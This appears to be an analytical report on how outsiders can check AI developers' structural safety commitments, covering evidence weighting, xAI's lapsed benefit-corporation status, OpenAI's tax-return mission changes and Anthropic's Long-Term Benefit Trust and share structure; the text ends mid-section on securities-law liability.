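# Checking AI Developers' Structural Safety Commitments from Outside

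## What outsiders can and cannot check about a safety commitment

AI developers promise the public that their models will behave safely, and some also make structural commitments, which are promises about how the company itself is organised, governed or resourced. Between them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and xAI (the maker of Grok) have written a public mission into their legal form, given trustees or committees power over directors and releases, and pledged computing power to safety research. Such commitments assume that commercial pressure will at some point favour a risky decision, and are meant to give somebody inside the company the standing or the means to resist it.

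Outsiders can check some of these promises far more easily than others. Anyone can read a company's charter, but only insiders can see when the company refuses a research team's request for chips. The dispute over OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to safety research centered on such refusals.

A recent announcement by Anthropic shows why a safety commitment is hard to check from outside. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment. The announcement may well be accurate, but a reader without access to Anthropic's data centres and staff lists cannot tell whether the company delayed pretraining for safety or would have had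 to delay it anyway because of a chip shortage.

### Levers, traces and proxies

A lever is a single structural device meant to protect safety, such as a board seat, a veto or a reserved share of compute. Compute is the computing power companies use to train, run and study AI models. A common unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour.

Some levers leave a public trace, a record that outsiders can read. Examples include securities filings, the charters of public benefit corporations, and frontier safety policies. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. In a frontier safety policy, a developer sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

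When outsiders cannot directly observe what a company has committed to, they often estimate it from a proxy that they can see. For example, they may use the number of safety papers a company publishes to estimate its spending on safety. The estimate can be too low if the company spends heavily on security work that it cannot publish, or too high if it publishes more papers without spending more. Proxies also tend to become less reliable with use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that once a metric becomes a target for compliance, people optimise the metric and neglect the outcome behind it.

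An attestation is a statement by an auditor or a device, based on non-public evidence, that a specified claim is true. An accountant who has read the ledgers can give one, and in principle a chip can too, by producing a cryptographically signed record of its own configuration and operating state. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The verification gap is the difference between what a company has promised and what outsiders can confirm.

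### Existence, use and effect

Suppose a company announces a committee with the power to block releases. The power exists if the company's bylaws grant it to the committee. The committee uses the power if it votes to hold a model back. The vote has an effect if the company then releases the model later, or in a safer form, than it would have without the vote.

An outsider who has established whether a lever exists still knows little about its use or effect. A committee might meet every month and approve everything. It might block a release that the engineers had already decided to postpone, so the company has used the lever without changing the outcome. It is harder to spot a lever that has a large effect but no recorded use, which can happen because executives who expect a veto may never bring the dangerous release to the committee. An outsider therefore can't tell from the absence of recorded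 vetoes whether a committee is strong or has no influence.

Evidence that a governance arrangement exists is also easier to find than evidence that it is used, and evidence of its effect is the scarcest. Company law and securities law require firms to document many governance arrangements, and some of those documents are public. Evidence of use is in minutes, emails and allocation ledgers, which stay inside the company. An arrangement's effect depends on what the company would have done without it, and even the people present when decisions were made may disagree about that.

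### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

Whether a piece of evidence is worth much depends on how often it would turn up if the promise were hollow. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if a commitment is kept than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if kept) ÷ P(evidence, if broken)

To update a belief, express it as odds and multiply by the ratio. A starting belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

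A published safety policy may be only weak evidence that a company sincerely means to follow it. Suppose that 95% of sincere companies would publish one, and that 80% of insincere companies would too, because customers and legislators expect it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so an observer who was 50% confident that the company was sincere would become about 54% confident after seeing the policy.

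Now suppose that an auditor who has seen the internal records reports that a company kept its commitment. Say that auditors would report this in 80% of cases where the company had kept it and in 10% of cases where it had not. The ratio is 8, the odds become 8 to 1, and belief rises to about 89%. (The percentages in both examples are illustrations, not measurements.)

A missing policy is much stronger evidence about a company's sincerity than a published one. On the figures above, 5% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones would publish no policy, a ratio of one quarter. By the same arithmetic, finding no policy lowers the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to 20%.

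Published policies are weak evidence mainly because they are easy to write. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which responsible developers bear the higher internal costs of safety while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense". Loose wording can make a policy even easier to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% for outside verification that its deployment safeguards were adequate. The developer had written only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, "as necessities dictate", which a company could say regardless of what it intended to do.

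The auditor's finding is strong evidence because an auditor would clear a company that had broken its commitment only 10% of the time. If the auditor depended on the company's goodwill and that rate were 40%, the ratio would fall to 2 and belief would reach only 67%. The terms on which auditors work therefore matter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, includes the conditions that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on what they find.

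Several weak pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they are independent. About twelve independent pieces, each as weak as the published policy, would match the auditor's single finding. A policy, a blog post and an interview with the chief executive are close to one piece of evidence, since the same few people may have approved all three. Nuclear inspectors handle this by comparing sources that could contradict each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks what a state declares against what inspectors find on site and what analysts collect from open sources, such as news reports and scientific papers (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

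### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) used legitimacy to explain why so many organisations have the same departments, programmes and procedures, even though research kept finding that daily work did not follow the official plan. Society comes to regard certain structures as the mark of a proper organisation, and an organisation that adopts them gains support and resources whether or not they improve the work. Where the structure and the work conflict, the organisation keeps both and loosens the connection between them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

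They also described how organisations maintain these inconsistencies. Managers leave goals vague, delegate to professionals whom nobody inspects, and avoid collecting data on results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote. Close inspection would only put the inconsistencies on record, so inspection becomes ceremonial too. None of this requires anyone to lie, because it depends largely on people assuming that their colleagues are acting in good faith.

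The theory grew out of work on schools, but Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling wherever output is hard to judge, including in research and development units. Safety research at an AI company seems to fit that description.

Later researchers tested the idea on large American corporations, where they could count what firms did after adopting a policy. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied share buyback programmes, in which a board authorises the company to repurchase a stated number of its own shares. Investors usually welcome these programmes, but many firms adopted one and then bought few shares or none. Westphal and Zajac had earlier found that 54% of firms that adopted a long-term incentive plan for executives never granted any shares under it. AI developers may differ from these companies, which faced ordinary shareholder pressure, but the figure suggests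 that it is not especially cynical to start with a 50% belief that a developer will carry out a commitment.

Investors did not reliably recognize when governance reforms were only symbolic. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, used ten years of data on more than 400 corporations and found that symbolic actions could draw a significant positive reaction from stockholders and deter more substantive governance reforms. If that carries over to AI, a symbolic safety commitment does some harm, because it relieves the pressure that might have produced an effective one.

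Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this literature had concentrated on the gap between policy and practice and had neglected the gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but does not achieve the policy's purpose. There is a policy–practice gap when a lever exists but is not used, and a means–ends gap when it is used but does not have the intended effect. A company could run every test its safety policy lists and file every report, yet still learn little about whether a model is dangerous.

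However, formal structures can also constrain what people do later. Meyer and Rowan themselves acknowledged that people who publicly commit to a structure also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". In the buyback study, Westphal and Zajac measured the chief executive's power over the directors with an index of four indicators, one of which was whether the chief executive also chaired the board. Firms with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their programmes. The effect was modest. A one-point rise in the index, roughly one standard deviation, went with a fall of 0.004 in a measure of implementation that averaged 0.09. Still, it suggests that a board with some independence can get an announced policy carried out.

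Disclosure rules may do more. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to report each quarter how many shares they had actually repurchased. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research service, the legal scholar Michael Simkovic followed 365 buybacks announced that year for 20 months and found that completion rates were substantially higher than in two studies from before the rule. A comparison across separate studies cannot rule out other causes, such as companies having more cash that year. But the rule did create a public record of actual repurchases, where previously only the announcement had been public.

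Buybacks are easy to check, though, because anyone with the records can count shares. Chip-hours can be counted in a similar way, but there is no such count for the independence of a committee's judgement.

### Who needs the evidence, and what companies may keep private

Regulators need outside checks to decide whether a voluntary promise is an adequate substitute for a rule, and investors need them because a company's safety record affects its legal and commercial risks. The public bears much of the risk but has the least access. Employees also need these checks, though they are easily overlooked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice, and that rival companies took an interest in the practice once candidates cited it as their reason for turning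 them down. Competition for recruits rewards good conduct only as far as candidates can tell a company's actual practice from its reputation, which they must do before they work there.

Companies still have legitimate reasons to keep some of the evidence private. A monthly breakdown of compute by project would show competitors which lines of research a company is betting on. Board minutes contain legal advice and discussions of named employees. Some safety information is itself dangerous. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because those details could help someone do it. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see non-public material, including compute allocation and governance records, under controls that protect the company's secrets.

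Developers could in principle show that they are keeping a commitment without making sensitive information public. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal scheme as one that shows one party that another is following agreed rules while keeping the most important secrets of both secure. Krawec gives a concrete version, borrowed from nuclear safeguards, in which a developer would submit an inventory of its data-centre hardware to a central verifier and the public would never see it. No such verifier exists yet, and Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now.

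Confidential checking also has a drawback. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement, and that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the danger of losing control of AI systems, where the science is young. Structural commitments ought to be easier to state precisely, but companies do not always try. No amount of access lets an auditor test a pledge to "prioritise" safety research unless the pledge specifies something that could turn out to be false, such as a fixed share of chip-hours in a named quarter.

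## Legal status and mission statements: xAI and OpenAI in public records

Outsiders can check two kinds of public record at almost no cost. Every US state keeps a register of the companies formed there and the documents they have filed. Most US charities must also describe their mission in a yearly tax return, Form 990, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) makes public. xAI's legal status appears in a state register, and OpenAI's stated mission appears in its tax returns. Both have changed, and each change was on file for some time before the press reported it.

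### How xAI gave up its benefit status

Elon Musk's X.AI Corp. was incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023. *Filing History* (2023), printed five weeks later from SilverFlume, the state's online business portal, lists ordinary for-profit articles of incorporation and shows no sign of benefit status. In late November the company filed as a benefit corporation, Nevada's term for a public benefit corporation, and The Information reported the filing before the end of the year. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the company's declared purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". That wording comes almost directly from Nevada's statute, which gives every benefit corporation the same purpose, so it is no evidence of xAI's plans for AI.

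xAI kept the status for about six months. It ended it in May 2024 with a filing to Nevada's secretary of state, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI. The public heard about this only in 2025, from a CNBC report that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relayed. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had dug out the filings.

xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court on 14 November 2024, when it joined Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, in a new version of the lawsuit against OpenAI. *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) described xAI as "a Nevada benefit corporation" that was suing so that AI development "proceeds in a safe and responsible manner". Musk verified the facts under penalty of perjury, to the best of his knowledge, which he based partly on his position as xAI's chief executive.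 Two weeks later he asked the court to block OpenAI's own planned restructuring. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), he argued that OpenAI was abandoning its mission as a "safety-first" charity.

OpenAI's lawyers also missed the change. In counterclaims of 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) called xAI "a public benefit corporation formed under the laws of Nevada", the same words Musk's complaint had used. On 5 May, Fortune (2025) named xAI alongside Anthropic as a company that had chosen that status. On 22 May, Musk (2025), in *Second Amended Complaint*, again called xAI a public benefit corporation, a year after that had stopped being true.

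Anyone checking that spring would have found four documents that agreed, but all four were wrong, and they were not independent of one another. A court order barred Musk's side from rewriting most of the complaint, according to a footnote in the May version, and OpenAI had little reason to check a claim its opponent had just sworn to. The most likely explanation for the error seems to be that lawyers reused an old description. xAI's larger shareholders should have known the description was wrong, because Nevada law requires holders of two-thirds of every class of shares to approve dropping the status.

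Nevada's register showed xAI's correct legal status the whole time. Reporters had looked when xAI was new and its structure was news, but the company did not announce that it had dropped its benefit-corporation status, so nothing prompted them to look again. By 28 August 2025, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a trade-secrets suit against a former employee described the company simply as "a Nevada corporation". Even a careful reader would not have noticed the change from that description, because a Nevada benefit corporation is also a Nevada corporation.

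### What benefit status requires

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider the interests of workers or the public only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Directors of a company with benefit status must instead consider several interests. Under Nevada Revised Statutes *Chapter 78B*, they must consider how a decision affects shareholders, employees, customers, the community and the environment, among others. They need not put any of these first unless the company has said it will prioritize a particular public benefit. A board that discussed the public interest and then chose the most profitable option would probably comply with this duty.

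The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm, requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. But a decision satisfies this duty if it is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

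Delaware public benefit corporations must report to their stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but need not show the report to anyone else unless their charter or bylaws require it. A Nevada benefit corporation must report every year, normally within 120 days of the end of its financial year, and post the report on its website, though it may leave out financial and proprietary information. It must assess itself against a standard written by an independent body. The statute does not require an outside audit or certification, although The Decoder reported that an outsider must carry out the assessment.

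If xAI's financial year ended in December, its first report would ordinarily have been due on 29 April 2024, shortly before it gave up the status. Experts who later looked into the case noted that xAI had never published one. Any outsider can spot a missing report, so reporting is a better test of conduct than the status itself. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging a different disclosure duty in court, a California law that requires AI developers to summarise their training data.

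Few people can enforce these duties. In Nevada, a suit can be brought by the company, a director, a shareholder with at least 2% of a class of shares, an owner of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the company's governing documents authorise. Even if they win, the company pays no damages for failing to create a public benefit. Delaware requires plaintiffs to hold 2% of the shares between them or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Musk's 2024 complaint gave OpenAI's valuation as $157 billion, and a 2% stake in a private company worth that much would cost about $3.1 billion. Neither statute lets members of the public sue merely because the company promised to benefit them.

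Delaware passed its public benefit corporation law in 2013, but its Court of Chancery first ruled in writing on what directors of these companies owe stockholders in a change of control in July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. The company was running out of cash and accepted a rescue deal from two existing lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. The lenders could convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round. Other stockholders sued the board committee that had approved the deal, arguing that it had not searched hard enough for a better one.

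The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation are not bound by the usual duty to seek the best price when control changes hands. He then dismissed the case under the safe harbour because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the public benefit or other people affected. Cooley points out that MPower won for that reason, "not because the record affirmatively demonstrated" any balancing. The ruling gives a safety-minded board more room to turn down a wealthy buyer that is careless about safety. It also shows that a court can clear directors without finding out whether they gave the public's interests any weight.

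Confirming a company's benefit status tells an outsider that a legal tool exists, but very little about its use or effect. xAI's case supports this, because for about a year after its status ended, nothing in the company's behaviour led its opponent in court or the press to check. The status is also not especially durable. Delaware abolished its supermajority requirement for leaving in 2020, and xAI did not keep the status for long despite Nevada's two-thirds rule.

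### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controlled the whole group when it filed the Form 990 tax returns discussed here. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, writes in *OpenAI quietly removes 'safely' from its mission*, published by BOOM, that the form has become a way for charities to signal their missions to the world. Software developer Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the IRS can also use the mission statement to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption. Willison extracted the statement from each return for 2016 to 2024 and compared them.

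| Tax year | Key words | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | First version |
| 2018, 2019 | As before | Dropped the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2020 | "benefit humanity" | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | OpenAI would now build safe AI itself |
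| 2022, 2023 | "safely benefits humanity" | Added "safely" |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Dropped every mention of safety, the words about financial return and the aim of distributing benefits widely |

Some press coverage got this history slightly wrong. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier return. The word appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although every return before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form. The count in the title is also wrong, because there were six versions and therefore five changes. The 2024 statement does not mention safety at all, which is a bigger change than the loss of the word "safely".

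Tax returns are a slow way to learn about such a change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* on 13 November 2024, more than ten months after the end of the year it covered. The 2024 return came out in November 2025. According to Gioino, Ebrahim was the first to notice the new wording. Gioino's article and Willison's comparison both date from February 2026.

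On its 2023 return, the nonprofit also reported two employees and expenses of about $2.9 million, while the companies it controlled built GPT-4 and ran ChatGPT. OpenAI listed safety research, testing by outside experts and its frontier safety policy among the year's accomplishments, but did not say on the return how much the group had spent on any of them.

### Were these changes only legal housekeeping?

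OpenAI can fairly argue that the 2024 wording only brought a tax form into line with its governing documents and left its directors' duties unchanged. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, already gave the mission in nearly the same words. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the same phrase from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. The passages of the 2015 founding certificate that OpenAI quoted to the court refer to technology that "will benefit the public" and do not mention safety.

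OpenAI's explanation fits that account. Gioino quotes the company as saying it had rephrased its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Gioino links the statement to the announcement of the restructuring, in which OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. But the statement may describe the earlier adoption of the Charter's wording, in which case OpenAI has not explained why it changed the tax return when it did.

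The housekeeping account explains the timing least well. OpenAI had left the mismatch between its Charter and its tax returns in place for years, and in 2022 it increased the mismatch by adding "safely". It then removed both the references to safety and the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the same tax return. In late 2024 it had raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured to let investors hold shares without a cap on profits. The deletion about financial return may be more informative than the deletion about safety, because it matches something the company was demonstrably doing.

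Ebrahim reads the changes as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. That seems too strong, since the company still lists safety online among the things its mission requires. Suppose, for illustration, that a company still committed to safety would have dropped the word 40% of the time, and one whose commitment had weakened would have done so 60% of the time. An observer who was 50% confident that the commitment was intact would then fall only to 40% after seeing the word dropped. Ebrahim argues more persuasively that it becomes harder to hold either board accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

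xAI's change is harder to describe as housekeeping, because it ended actual legal duties. The directors no longer had to consider the public, shareholders lost the right to sue over the company's public purpose, and xAI no longer had to publish an annual report. None of these duties was strong, but the report was the one that an outsider could have checked.

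## Board control: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its securities filing

Benefit status lets directors weigh the public interest, but stockholders still choose the directors. To change this, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and gave it the power to elect most of the board. Directors elected by the trust should find it easier to put safety ahead of revenue than directors elected by investors.

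For most of the first three years, outsiders relied largely on Anthropic's summary of how the trust worked. They learned more from the company's certificate of incorporation, and still more from the registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2023

Anthropic announced in 2023 that it had created Class T stock, which only the trust could hold. The stock let the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. Their number would rise over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

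Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and stay out of ordinary commercial decisions. For example, they might make sure that executives had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and disclosed that it had included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give a figure for any stage.

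*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a longer account from the trust's designers, listed who could amend the arrangement. The trustees could amend it with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it alone, which the designers defended as protection for stockholders against the trustees.

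The stockholders' override became the main target of early criticism. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The override's importance depended largely on the percentage needed to use it, which the announcement did not give. If a few large investors could reach that percentage, the trustees would have their powers only as long as those investors allowed, but if it took nearly every stockholder, the override would hardly matter.

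### What the certificate of incorporation added

In September 2026, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. Anyone can order a copy from the state of Delaware. On 7 October, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, analyzed what the amended certificate showed about control of the company.

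The board had seven seats. Common stockholders elected two directors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela. Investors with preferred stock elected one, apparently Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four, so Anthropic had kept its promise that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

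The certificate contained no provision letting other stockholders overrule the trust, according to loops. One clause allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. The stockholders' power to override the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published.

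The certificate referred to a second unpublished document, a "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently signed. loops pointed out that it might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Such a contract could have taken away much of the trust's freedom without making anything in the 2023 announcement false.

The certificate also gave examples of actions that Anthropic had to notify the trust about in advance, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A right to notice is weaker than a veto, and press reports did not always distinguish the two. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. Neither Anthropic's 2023 description nor loops's reading of the certificate indicates that the trust has a direct veto. The trust could try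 to stop a decision through its directors, but that would take longer and depend on their agreement.

By then outsiders also knew the structure was about to change. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had revealed that the co-founders would get extra votes for the first time. Its later article, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve collective control for all seven.

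### How control works under the registration statement

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must normally register them first with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
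| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and others, including the co-founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

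The trust uses its Class T share to fill four of the seven board seats, and the co-founders use their Class F share to fill the other three. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many shares the company issues, so it decides any such vote by itself. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

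The board oversees the executives, who decide how to train and release Claude. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), Anthropic explicitly denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the trust objected to a release, it would have to persuade its directors or replace them. It could not give them orders, because Delaware directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, whoever elected them.

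The co-founders vote their share as a group. If most of them can't agree, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors would decide the matter. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* This would slow any investor trying to replace the directors whom the trust does not elect. The trust's share does not expire.

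Anthropic's later investors appear to have lost their guaranteed board seat, a change that outsiders could easily miss without comparing the registration statement with the 2023 announcement. Anthropic created the seat in 2023 to give those investors direct representation "into the future". Under the new structure, the co-founders' share decides the election of every director the trust does not choose.

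Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among them, as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The trust agreement became public 19 days after loops complained that it was secret. No exhibit on the list is called a voting agreement. The list does include a stockholders' agreement, which may have replaced it, since investors in private companies usually write their voting agreements to expire when the company goes public. Its terms may differ, so outsiders still need the old agreement to know whether the trust was free to choose the directors it appointed before the listing.

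Some of the exhibits disclosed arrangements that had attracted little attention. For example, two irrevocable proxies let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by two charities. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, which SEC rules allow for confidential terms that are not material.

Anthropic amended the filing in early November to add third-quarter accounts and new text about AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The main terms of control seem not to have changed. On 19 November, the day the company went public, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still reported that the trust could appoint four of seven directors and that the founders held 50.1% of the general vote.

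### Who can overrule the trust

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which has no economic value. Rijo notes that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a rival.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's leaders and employees now control the override. Its designers justified it in 2023 as protection for stockholders, who then included the outside investors. Amazon and Google, whose investments might have made them the most obvious threat to the trust, hold Class N stock and ordinarily cannot vote.

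The size of the required vote is less certain. The 2023 accounts give no percentage, the thresholds were due to rise, and Anthropic may have rewritten the clause for the listing. The trust agreement sets the actual figure. If it is a high percentage of general votes, the co-founders could not reach it alone, even after adding the roughly 240 million Class A shares that each of them owns to their 50.1%, but nobody else could reach it without them.

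The trustees can also agree to changes. Under the 2023 terms, they could do so with the stockholders, or with the directors alone until the trust had the power to elect a majority of the board. Delaware law ordinarily gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment to the certificate that would adversely alter its powers, so amending the certificate would not be an easy way to bypass the trustees. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement among several parties.

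An override that needs employees' votes could restrain the co-founders if employees sided with the trustees, but events at OpenAI suggest they might not. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees did not have.

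### What the rosters show about independence

The trust has not always had the board majority that its stock allows. It gained a majority in mid-April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but lost it in May when Jay Kreps, another director it had elected, resigned. By 7 October the trust had not replaced Kreps, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others. In a tie, Dario Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote.

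Anthropic's registration statement allows for this because it says the trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. The vacancy shows that the trust went about five months without using a power it had, but not why. The trustees may have been searching carefully for someone willing to join just before a stock market listing, or may have felt no urgency because they trusted the management. Also, directors elected by the same group don't necessarily vote together.

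Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and by October 2026 only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Zachary Robinson, another original trustee, was leaving and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was joining. Lichtenberg's October list does not include Cuéllar. The fifth place was empty, and the list names four trustees: Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment five days before the filing.

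High turnover might mean that trustees left because they objected to something, but some turnover is to be expected, since trustees serve one-year terms and have demanding jobs elsewhere. Robinson spoke warmly of Anthropic's leaders when leaving, but this is only weak evidence against an objection, because people usually leave such posts politely whatever they think. Turnover clearly makes oversight harder, though, because new trustees must supervise co-founders who have been there since the beginning and know far more about the company.

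Anthropic describes the trustees in the registration statement as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research group devoted to making AI systems safe, and who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

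How trustees are chosen also affects their independence. Anthropic says that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Outsiders can't tell whether the company merely comments on candidates, which would be harmless, or can in practice reject them, which would make the trustees less independent than their formal powers suggest. Keeping trustees free of a financial interest in Anthropic removes one conflict but may not address later employment. A trustee who hoped to become an executive there would have a reason to please management, so it is worth checking where former trustees go to work.

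According to the Reuters report, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust elected Narasimhan, and loops inferred by elimination that it also elected Liddell. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee has some formal independence. Outsiders can't tell from its membership how often it meets, what information it receives or whether it has ever opposed a release.

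The nominating committee is less independent because it includes Daniela Amodei, a senior Anthropic executive. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from having a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust is meant to make the board more independent of commercial interests, but Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to give an executive a formal part in choosing board candidates.

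### Why a securities filing is stronger evidence than a blog post

A company takes a much bigger legal risk by making a false statement in a registration statement than by making it on its website. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the registered shares sue if the document, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

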